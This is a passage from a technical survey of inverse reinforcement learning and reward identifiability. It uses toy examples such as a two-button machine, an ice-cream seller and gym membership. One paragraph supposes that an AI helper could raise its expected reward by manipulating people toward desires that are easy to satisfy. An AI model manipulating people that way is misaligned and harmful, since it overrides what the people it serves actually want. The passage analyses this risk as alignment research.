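| Fixed cost | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Resale value | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Value of a 20% entry subsidy | 2 | 0.56 | 3.8 |

All three versions imply the same decisions about entering and leaving, and the same response to a flat payment of 2 for each new firm. They imply different responses to a subsidy that covers 20% of the entry cost. If the fixed cost were zero, a firm could repeatedly profit by entering for 15.2 after the subsidy and selling its equipment one period later for 18, which is worth 16.2 today. Kalouptsidi and colleagues got the same result in a larger simulation, where the model with no fixed costs overstated how often firms would enter and leave. Setting the resale value to zero can even make the estimated entry cost negative, and then a percentage subsidy seems to discourage entry.

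An economist who doesn't want to pick one of these assumptions can report a range. If she assumes only that the fixed cost and the resale value aren't negative, the subsidy is worth between 0.56 and 3.8 to a new firm. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) gives a general method for calculating such bounds.

A wrong reward can correctly predict how people respond to one change but not how the same people respond to another. In a model of American farmland, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops and pays a cost to switch. An earlier study by Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on the resale price of land, which they used, under some assumptions about the land market, to measure $V(s)$, the one number per state that behavior leaves undetermined. The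 prices were inconsistent with the zero costs. Yet the models with and without the zero-cost assumption predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. They disagreed even about the direction of the response to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax might cause.

The effect of changing the dynamics is generally not identified. The effect of giving one group of people another group's rewards is also not identified, except in special cases, because each group's rewards contain their own unknown $h$. Restricting the reward to a formula with few parameters helps a good deal. For instance, many economists have asked what would happen if market conditions became more volatile, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most of the published answers are identified if the formula is right.

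Predicting whether people will be better off is harder than predicting what they will do. Suppose the café's customer likes tea on rainy days and juice on sunny ones. If the climate becomes rainier, we can predict that she will buy more tea, but not whether she will be happier, because we can't learn from her purchases how she feels about rain.

We may still be able to infer from her behavior how much better one policy is than another for her, provided that the dynamics stay the same. The shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so it cancels when we subtract one total from another. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore use the log-probability reward as a stand-in for the true one. In the machine, an agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there earns a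 true total of 1, and one that remains in A earns 0. With log-probability rewards of −0.47 and −0.97 a period, the totals are −0.95 and −1.95, and the difference is again 1. We could use this to estimate how much Zurcher would lose if the city made him replace engines at 150,000 miles instead of 200,000, without knowing any of his costs. The answer would be in units of noise, so we would need one known price to convert it to dollars. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to put valid confidence intervals on such estimates when the choice probabilities come from flexible machine-learning methods.

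### Matching the data to the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this way of thinking from behavior to other kinds of data. Let $f(R)$ be the data we would get, in unlimited amounts, if the true reward were $R$, and let $g(R)$ be the answer we want to compute. The data are sufficient for this use if

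$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards, so that rewards we can't tell apart never give different answers. If $g$ is another kind of data, the same condition means that $f$ is no more ambiguous than $g$. This puts many kinds of data in order, though some pairs aren't comparable because each reveals something the other doesn't. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone.

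The rewards that Skalse and colleagues consider can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. For a fixed environment, they find:

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A softmax agent's policy | Shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
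| Softmax comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Also the scale, and in some environments the relative size of rewards |

Any of these except error-free comparisons is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. Softmax comparisons do so well partly because the theorem assumes annotators can compare a single step with an empty clip, which reveals whether the step is good or bad in absolute terms. It also assumes that annotators sum the rewards in each clip and make errors of exactly the softmax form.

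Transfer to a new environment is much harder. Suppose a door leads to a red room half the time and a blue room half the time. Adding 10 to the reward for ending up in the red room and subtracting 10 for the blue one doesn't change behavior, because the average reward stays the same. But if the chance of the red room rises to 60% in a new environment, the same adjustment raises the average by 2. Such errors can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, we can choose any average reward for each action and find a reward function that produces it while still fitting the agent's policy perfectly.

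The theorem describes a worst case and assumes that the reward can depend on the next state in any way. It also applies only to inference from behavior, not from comparisons of clips. An annotator who sees one clip end in the red room and another in the blue room can say which she prefers, and this rules out the false bonus of 10. But her comparisons can't determine the reward for a transition that was impossible in the old environment, such as reaching B from A by pressing "stay".

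### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity remains in every environment, because multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes what it would do. They also count the constant reward as representational. *Experimental* ambiguity may be removed by observing the agent in a different environment. Suppose an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Square $y$ might also be worth something, but less than $x$. If we add walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$, we know that $y$ is worth something and roughly how it compares with $x$.

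If the observer can choose any dynamics, the agent makes no errors, and its reward depends only on the state, she needs very few experiments. She can pair off the states, let the agent choose which state in each pair to remain in, and pair the chosen states again for the next round. With 1,000 states, ten rounds find the best state, and ten more find the worst. She then applies the method that revealed the café customer's utility for coffee to all the other states at once, offering the agent in each one a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Ten rounds of adjusting the odds give every reward to within about a thousandth of the full range.

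Nobody can rearrange a real environment so freely, but two environments are often enough. Cao and colleagues consider two softmax agents with the same reward and known dynamics. The rewards that fit the first agent differ by shaping terms computed from the first agent's dynamics, and the rewards that fit the second differ by shaping terms computed from the second's. A reward that fits both can therefore differ from the true one only by something that is a shaping term under both dynamics. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if

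$$w(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\beta \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In that case, the reward is identified up to a constant.

On the machine with the original wiring and $\sigma = 1$, the agent pressed "stay" 38% of the time in A and 62% of the time in B. If it wants to be in B and knows about the swap, it will now press "stay" 62% of the time in A and 38% of the time in B. The equivalent reward, which penalizes particular buttons, predicts no change, so a few dozen presses would be enough to refute that reward. Because the two wirings are value-distinguishing, the same observations also rule out the reward from the wrong anchor and every other wrong reward that fit the original behavior. Being in B must be worth exactly 1 more than being in A, whichever button the agent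 presses.

The environments have to differ enough to produce a detectable change in the agent's behavior. Suppose that instead of swapping the wires, the electrician leaves a loose connection, so that "move" fails once in 100 presses. In theory this also identifies the reward, but the agent would choose its preferred button 62.19% of the time instead of 62.25%, and it would take millions of presses to detect the difference.

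Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland and colleagues restate it as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics, which a computer can check quickly, and prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient. They also identify a common situation in which no number of environments can resolve the ambiguity. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the agent's preferences about that part alone never affect its choices, as with the café customer's attitude to rain.

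The remaining ambiguity about an agent's reward often doesn't matter for predicting its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two environments will give the right policy in a third exactly when we would learn nothing more about the reward by observing the agent there. They tested this on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. After observing the agent under four distributions of wind, they couldn't identify its reward, but any reward that fitted the observations gave the best policy under every other distribution. They also studied a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. Observations with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 left much of the reward undetermined, but were enough to predict what the firm would do when the shocks were 0.6.

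### Choosing which environments to observe

Changing an environment is often easier than collecting demonstrations in it. A robotics lab can put a heavier object on the table in a minute, but then a skilled person has to demonstrate moving it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments to use when the number of demonstrations is limited. They assume a finite list of available dynamics, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a softmax expert whose noise level the observer knows.

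Their method first goes through the list in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the dynamics under which the expert's behavior would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They measure success by the worst loss over the whole list, where loss is how much true reward the expert would give up by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward.

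After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, this loss is at most proportional to $1/(nm)$, apart from logarithmic factors. It shrinks faster than the error in an estimated weight, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nm}$, because a policy slightly off the optimum loses an amount proportional to the square of the error. The number of dynamics on the list affects how long the first phase takes but not the rate afterward. Dynamics that aren't on the list may add a further loss that no amount of data removes, because they can make the policy depend on a part of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

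Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method got 100 demonstrations, chosen from ten sets of dynamics, and then faced 1,000 new ones. In one version of the test the ten sets all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some were nearly alike while others were very different. The numbers are worst losses, multiplied by 100:

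| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively helps most when they differ unevenly, because taking turns then wastes many demonstrations on near copies. More surprisingly, the bottom two rows show that a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert. The Lucas critique explains why a copied policy can fail, but it doesn't imply that the first reward that fits will do better.

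In a second test, with 100 small mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The theorem doesn't cover the version that achieved this, which skips the first phase. The version it does cover caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares equally.

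### Carrying a reward to a new environment

Sometimes all the demonstrations come from one environment, such as a closed test track, and the engineer wants a policy for another, such as city streets. She may have data on how cars move through the streets, but none showing what an expert would do there. If she infers a reward from the track and then finds the policy that earns the most of it on the streets, she is treating the estimated reward as exact, so any error in it carries over into the choice of policy.

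*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) proposes solving the equations for both environments together, so that the estimate for the track accounts for which errors would matter on the streets. The paper proves that small errors in solving the track's equations then no longer have a first-order effect on the values computed for the streets. Errors from limited data on the dynamics remain under both procedures. The guarantees also require the track data to cover the situations that a good policy would lead to on the streets. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

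With unlimited data, the joint method and the two-step method give the same answer, so the improvement is purely statistical. Both need an assumption like the anchor to pick one reward from the many that fit the test-track data. If we applied either method to the machine and assumed that "stay" earns 0 in both states, more data would only make us more confident that the agent will go to A after the swap. Villin and colleagues' method needs no anchor because it uses observations of the expert under several dynamics, which an engineer with only a test track doesn't have.

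### If the reward isn't shared

All these methods assume that the reward is the same in every environment and that the agent chooses in a known way, usually by softmax with correct beliefs about the dynamics. Villin and colleagues allow the expert to fall short of this, which adds an error proportional to the shortfall. With a single environment we could never detect a failure of these assumptions, because for any softmax policy there is a reward that fits it. With two environments we sometimes can, because there may be no reward that fits the agents' behavior in both. Cao and colleagues prove that if such a reward exists, it is identified up to a constant.

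In the machine, if the agent has the same reward in A and B, the swap must change the log odds of pressing "stay" by equal and opposite amounts in the two. Suppose the agent adapts in A, where it now presses "stay" 62% of the time, but keeps pressing it 62% of the time in B. Then no single reward fits both records. Perhaps the agent's goal changed along with the wiring, or perhaps it hasn't yet worked out what the buttons do in B. We can't tell which from the contradiction alone, but observing a third wiring would add two more such checks.

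A failure can also go unnoticed. Suppose the agent never finds out about the swap and presses each button as often as before. The log odds don't change in either state, so the records pass the test. Up to a constant, the only reward that fits both records is the equivalent one, which penalizes particular buttons. We would conclude that the agent cares which button it presses, when it actually wants to be in B and is wrong about how to get there.

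## Can goals be separated from beliefs and mistakes?

Suppose the agent at the two-button machine presses "move" in A and "stay" in B, each 62% of the time. If it believes the buttons do what their labels say, it wants to be in B. If it believes the wires have been swapped, so that "move" keeps the machine where it is and "stay" switches it, then it wants to be in A. These two agents have opposite goals but behave identically. An agent that expects each button to do the opposite of its label a quarter of the time would have to care twice as much about being in B as one that trusts the labels to press the buttons at the same rates.

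Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent has correct beliefs and makes only random errors. Neither assumption is safe for people.

### Probability times utility

An ice-cream seller is indifferent between \$100 if it rains tomorrow and \$100 if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather are equally likely and value money equally either way. Or she may think there is an 80% chance of dry weather but value money four times as much when it rains, because she sells nothing then.

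Let $u$ be a utility function for money, and suppose a bet pays her $x$ if it stays dry and $y$ if it rains. Then

$$0.5\,u(x) + 0.5\,u(y) \;=\; 0.8\,[0.625\,u(x)] + 0.2\,[2.5\,u(y)].$$

One seller thinks dry and rainy weather are equally likely, and her utility is $u$ in both. Another gives dry weather a probability of 0.8, and her utility is $0.625\,u$ when it's dry and $2.5\,u$ when it rains. For both sellers, probability times utility is $0.5\,u$ in each kind of weather, so they rank every bet the same way. Even if we observed unlimited bets, we could infer only this product for each state of the world, not the probability and utility separately.

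In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences among bets can determine probabilities as well as utilities. His axioms require, roughly, that a person rank prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and that changing the size of the prize not change which event she would rather bet on. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, only one set of probabilities can be combined with a utility function that doesn't depend on the weather to fit them. The utility on the right side of the equation does depend on the weather, so Savage's theorem gives the probability on the left side, a 50% chance of rain.

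The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni, among others, have questioned this restriction, which is often false. A person buying life insurance, for example, presumably knows that money will be of little use to them after they die. A subtler objection applies even to people who satisfy all the axioms. Both sides of the equation describe the same preferences, so if the seller's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms under one description, they also do under the other. Her choices give no reason to favor the description in which utility doesn't depend on the weather. Savage's probabilities are unique because of a convention, and they may not match her actual beliefs.

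Drèze pointed out that choices can be more informative when people have some influence over which state occurs. If the seller could pay to make rain less likely, the amount she was willing to pay would help show how her utility in rain compares with her utility in dry weather. Choices among fixed bets don't contain this information.

### Testing beliefs and utility together

If we assume that utility doesn't depend on the weather, some lists of bets can't be explained by any combination of beliefs and a utility function of the usual kind. Echenique and Saito found an exact test for such lists in 2015, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it on AI systems.

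Suppose the seller can buy rain claims, which pay \$100 if it rains, and dry claims, which pay \$100 if it stays dry. In the first week a rain claim costs 2 and a dry claim costs 1, and she buys two rain claims and one dry claim. In the second week both cost 1, and she buys three rain claims and four dry ones. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because she couldn't have afforded the second week's claims in the first week.

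If she dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth less to her in the state where she already has more. In the first week she chose to have more money in the rain, although rain claims cost twice as much, so she must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, with a probability of at least 2/3. In the second week she chose to have more money in dry weather at equal prices, so she must think the probability of rain is at most 1/2, and no single belief satisfies both conditions.

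To state the general test, let $x_t(s)$ be what a person will receive in state $s$ from her purchases in week $t$, and let $p_t(s)$ be the price of a claim on that state. If she has beliefs $\mu$ and a concave utility function $u$, the last unit of money she spends on each claim should bring her the same expected benefit, so that

$$\mu(s)\,u'(x_t(s)) = \lambda_t\, p_t(s).$$

Now list some comparisons in which she receives more in one case than in another, $x_{t_i}(s_i) > x_{t'_i}(s'_i)$. Choose them so that each state and each week appears equally often on the larger side and the smaller side. Echenique and Saito's axiom requires that

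$$\prod_i \frac{p_{t_i}(s_i)}{p_{t'_i}(s'_i)} \le 1.$$

The reason is that when we substitute for the prices, all the $\mu$s and $\lambda$s cancel, leaving the marginal utility of the larger amounts divided by that of the smaller amounts. This can't exceed 1 if $u$ is concave. For the seller, the first week gives a ratio of 2/1 and the second a ratio of 1/1, so the product is 2 and she fails the test. Echenique and Saito proved that the axiom is also sufficient, so anyone who satisfies it on a finite list of purchases is maximizing expected utility for some beliefs and some concave utility function. A linear program can run the test.

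Andrews also proposes a measure of how badly someone fails, which works like the CCEI. It counts one amount as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor $e$, and the score is the largest $e$ at which no violation remains. The seller scores 0.75, because her second-week amounts, 3 and 4, no longer conflict with the first week's once the 4 is reduced by a quarter to 3.

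She could have good reasons for failing. Perhaps she needs about \$200 on a rainy day to cover her rent, and after that she would rather have money for a day out in the sun. Her utility then depends on the weather, and Echenique and Saito have a weaker test for that case, which she passes. But passing it tells us nothing about how likely she thinks rain is. Someone who enjoys gambling could also fail the original test while maximizing expected utility, because the theorem assumes that $u$ is concave. (Afriat's theorem needed no such assumption.)

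### Assuming the beliefs or assuming the goal

An observer of sequential behavior who knows neither the reward nor the beliefs has a lot to infer. In the two-button machine, the observer must infer four rewards, four beliefs about where each button leads, and a discount factor from the two numbers that describe the agent's policy.

Economists usually avoid having to infer beliefs from behavior by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs are correct and the observer can estimate them from what actually happened. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It seems reasonable for someone as experienced as Harold Zurcher. It is harder to defend for a family choosing flood insurance or a patient choosing between treatments, since they have had little chance to learn the probabilities.

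When the goal is obvious, the observer can instead infer the beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether the world's best professionals serve to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If a server mixes directions as game theory recommends, every way of serving should give the same chance of winning the service game, because otherwise the server could do better by using the stronger serves more often. Anderson and colleagues tested this hypothesis and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming to compute the best strategy against each receiver, and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning.

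Rawat and Rust explain how to infer a tennis server's beliefs from observed serves. The observer assigns the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, assumes a simple form for beliefs about how serve direction affects the next point, and works out which beliefs would make the actual serves optimal. The answer depends on assuming that the server cares only about winning. An observer who assumed instead that professionals know the true probabilities would have to conclude that they want something besides winning, such as saving a sore shoulder. Both accounts could fit the same serves, and the first is more convincing mainly because we know a lot about why people play professional tennis.

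### What the agent chose to notice

Sometimes the observer knows the probabilities but can't see how much the agent has found out. For example, suppose an inspector examines machine parts, half of which are cracked. She earns \$1 for each correct verdict on a cheap part and \$10 for each correct verdict on an expensive one. Her verdicts are right 90% of the time for cheap parts and 70% of the time for expensive ones. She might be making mistakes, or she might be limiting how closely she looks because it is tiring. Economists call the second possibility *rational inattention*.

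Caplin and Dean published a test for it in 2015, which Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate and connect to Afriat's theorem. The observer knows the agent's utility and how often she takes each action in each state, but not what information she gathered or what it cost her. The test has two parts. First, each action must be the best one given how often each state holds when she takes it. The inspector passes, because most of the parts she calls cracked are cracked. Second, she shouldn't be able to gain by moving her attention from one problem to another. Let $J(\alpha_j, U_k)$ be the expected utility of using the information from problem $j$ to make decisions in problem $k$. For any cycle of problems,

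$$\sum_k J(\alpha_k, U_k) \;\ge\; \sum_k J(\alpha_{k+1}, U_k).$$

The cost of information doesn't appear in this condition because rearranging the same attention leaves the total cost unchanged. The inspector earns an average of \$0.90 on a cheap part and \$7 on an expensive one, or \$7.90 for the pair. If she swapped how closely she looks at each kind, she would earn \$0.70 and \$9, or \$9.70. If looking closely costs the same for both kinds of part, no cost of attention can justify her behavior.

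Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that this second condition is a special case of Afriat's inequalities, with information in place of baskets of goods and all the multipliers $\lambda$ equal. If we let the multipliers differ, as Afriat did, the test becomes weaker. The inspector then passes if a dollar earned on cheap parts counts for at least ten times as much as one earned on expensive parts, which seems an odd way to value money. The example shows that the strict test's ability to reject behavior comes from assuming we already know what she wants.

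In inverse reinforcement learning, the utility is unknown, so researchers have searched for a utility and an information cost that together satisfy these inequalities. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak did this in 2020 to model people commenting on YouTube videos. But a constant utility with zero information cost satisfies the inequalities for any behavior, so an observer who knows neither the goal nor the cost needs further restrictions.

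### Any goal fits, given the right mistakes

The results so far assume that the agent does the best it can with what it believes or chooses to find out. But people also fail to act on their goals when they procrastinate, forget, or pay more for something because of an irrelevant number they have just seen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can infer both a person's goal and how she falls short of it.

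Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and the *planner* $p$ maps a reward function to behavior, including all the agent's errors and biases. They consider the best case for the observer, in which she knows the agent's entire policy $\pi$, meaning what it would do in every situation. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them fit. The proof uses the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

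Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, as it did when the planner was known, because the policy already covers every situation. Here are five pairs that fit an agent at the two-button machine that always presses "move" in A and "stay" in B:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what is best in the long run | 1 for being in B |
| Does what is worst in the long run | −1 for being in B |
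| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything |
| Does what pays most right now | 1 for pressing the observed button |
| Does what pays least right now | −1 for pressing the observed button |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three *degenerate* pairs, and we can construct them for any policy. In the fourth, the reward is for whatever was done, and here it fits with a planner that never looks ahead. The second row comes from negating both the planner and the reward in the first. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, the observed policy. So whenever a pair fits, so does a pair with exactly the opposite goal.

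This would be a serious problem for anyone building an AI system to help the agent. If a policy earns $V^{\pi}_R$ under reward $R$ and the best policy earns $V^*_R$, its *regret* is the difference. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\,\left[V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',\,R}\,\left[V^*_R - V^{\pi'}_R\right].$$

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose it has to put the agent in one of two rooms, each worth between −1 and 1. Choosing the wrong room can produce a regret of 2. Flipping a coin limits the worst expected regret to 1, which is the lowest limit the helper can guarantee. This is a worst-case result. A helper with good reason to think some rewards more likely than others could expect to do much better, but according to the first theorem,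 behavior alone can't provide that reason.

The problem gets worse if the helper can also change what people do. Suppose manipulative advertising leads people to buy something they had ignored. They may have been rational all along and want this product whenever they see the advertisement, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Both explanations fit all their behavior, with and without advertising. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that gives the first explanation even a small probability may increase its expected reward by pushing people toward desires that are easy to satisfy.

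### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most of these pairs look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that rejecting contrived explanations in favor of simple ones, as scientists routinely do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and argue in three steps.

No planner-reward pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, because short, fixed instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turn the policy into any of them. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations in at most $c$ extra bits.

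Under the same condition, negating both the planner and the reward provably changes the pair's complexity by at most $c$ bits. So an observer who prefers simple explanations can't rely on simplicity to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite.

The last step is a conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches our own judgment of what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that they can't define "reasonable" formally, and give evidence instead. In one experiment on anchoring, people looked at the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning has to include every such detail. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a 1974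 study, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a pair has to settle all these questions, it contains information that the policy doesn't.

This evidence seems to me weaker than the theorems, because it mostly concerns how unsettled our judgments are. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior might simulate a brain that contains something like a goal and a planner, and pointing to them might take only a few more bits. Even then, the degenerate pairs of planner and goal would be about as simple as the right pair, so simplicity still wouldn't identify the right one.

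Which explanation is simplest depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable one. Their theorems also allow a language to favor a person's true goal over its opposite by a wide margin. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a ten-bit difference makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. But another language might favor the opposite goal, and the observer would need some reason other than simplicity to choose between the languages.

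Different measures of simplicity don't help much. If we also count computing time, the planner that ignores the reward still runs about as fast as the policy. If we require only the reward to be simple, a reward of zero is simplest. If we require only the planner to be simple, the planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward does well.

### Assuming something about the mistakes

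People often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they didn't get from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. The theorem allows any planner, so an observer can avoid its conclusion by ruling some planners out.

Under softmax choice, opposite goals can produce the same behavior. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for tea, coffee and juice with a noise level $\sigma$ of 1 give the same choice probabilities as utilities of −3, −2 and 0 with $\sigma$ set to −1. When we take $\sigma$ to be positive, we assume that people tend to choose what they like. Few would dispute this assumption, but a record of which drinks people chose can't establish it.

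Other researchers allow for more kinds of error. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) describe agents by a few interpretable parameters, such as how flexible their decisions are and how optimistic their beliefs are. The agents can be wrong about the environment and can update their beliefs incorrectly. Fitting the model finds the agent in this family that best matches the observed behavior, so the result depends on how the researcher defined the family. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that they impose some factors in order to learn others.

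Assuming a planner that is nearly right can still lead an observer to a completely wrong goal. A loose connection that makes the machine's "move" button fail once in 100 presses should, as we saw, change the agent's behavior by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But suppose the agent never notices the fault and goes on exactly as before. If the observer has unlimited data from before and after the fault and assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, she will conclude that it cares only about which buttons it presses. If somebody then swapped the wires and told the agent, her prediction of its behavior would be exactly wrong.

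Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in papers from 2023 and 2024, studied how wrong assumptions about an agent's planning affect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Misjudging the noise level of a softmax agent is harmless, since it only rescales the inferred reward. But small errors about the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate concluded that IRL is highly sensitive to mild errors in the assumed model of planning.

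Getting the planner exactly right may not be enough either. The usual discounting by $\beta^t$ is the only kind under which an agent never changes its mind merely because time has passed. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, with a weight such as $1/(1+t)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising in the next period has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit in the period after that is worth $30$. At the start, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the person prefers it to going home. Once he has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so he would rather go home.

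Whether a person buys a gym membership depends on whether he expects to follow through on his plan to exercise. A *naive* person buys the membership and never uses it. A *sophisticated* person foresees that he won't go, so he doesn't buy it. A *resolute* person buys it and exercises as planned. An observer who assumed standard discounting would find the naive person's behavior puzzling and would have to infer that he enjoys owning a membership.

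Even if the observer knows that he is naive, exactly how he discounts, and how often he makes softmax errors, she can't tell whether he has the rewards in the example or gets 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefit. This is because, under both sets of rewards, buying is worth 1 more to him at the start than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less to him afterward than going home. But if we count all periods equally, he should exercise under the first set, for a total of 13, and skip exercising under the second.

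Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment that must end after a limited number of steps. If the person's weight on the next period differs from the discount factor we want to apply, every reward function has an alternative that implies the same behavior for him but a different best policy under our discount factor. More varied observations might help. For example, we could offer the gym-goer a membership that commits him to exercise. With the rewards in the example, he would accept the commitment at no cost because he expects to exercise anyway. With the alternative rewards, he would pay to avoid it.

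### Setting a limit on the mistakes

A more cautious observer might assume only that the mistakes aren't too costly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward that demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. She keeps every reward function that satisfies

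$$\text{(best possible total under } R) - \text{(demonstrator } k\text{'s total under } R) \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

for all the demonstrators at once. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

This can work even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Suppose a city has three couriers and three shortcuts, each of which saves a minute. Each courier knows and takes two shortcuts but misses a different third one, so each loses one minute, and we set the limit on each courier's loss at 1. If the couriers disliked all the shortcuts, each would lose 2 by taking two of them, which is over the limit. If they disliked just one, the couriers who take it would lose 1 for that and 1 for the shortcut they miss, again 2. If we fix the combined size of the three rewards at 3, only the true values satisfy all three limits. Kim and colleagues prove a general version, in which the demonstrators have to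 cover enough situations that every wrong reward would put at least one of them over the limit.

The result depends on the limits. If we declare a limit of 2 instead of 1, the reward for avoiding shortcuts satisfies all three constraints. And if each courier knows only one shortcut and misses two, each loses 2 under the true reward but only 1 under its opposite, so any limit loose enough to keep the true reward also keeps its opposite. The observer therefore has to know how badly people do at a goal she hasn't yet identified. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so they choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad.

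They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. With all 20 demonstrators, the shortfall was 0.002, against 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL. In the other version, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while for maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL rewards whatever people do most often, and most demonstrators did not take any given shortcut. The method failed on the couriers who each knew one shortcut, but the demonstrators on the grid had more in common, since they were all heading for the same square and otherwise took the best route there.

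A smaller test used a language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five different tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. After training on all five, the model chose the correct answer over a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

### Evidence beyond the behavior to be explained

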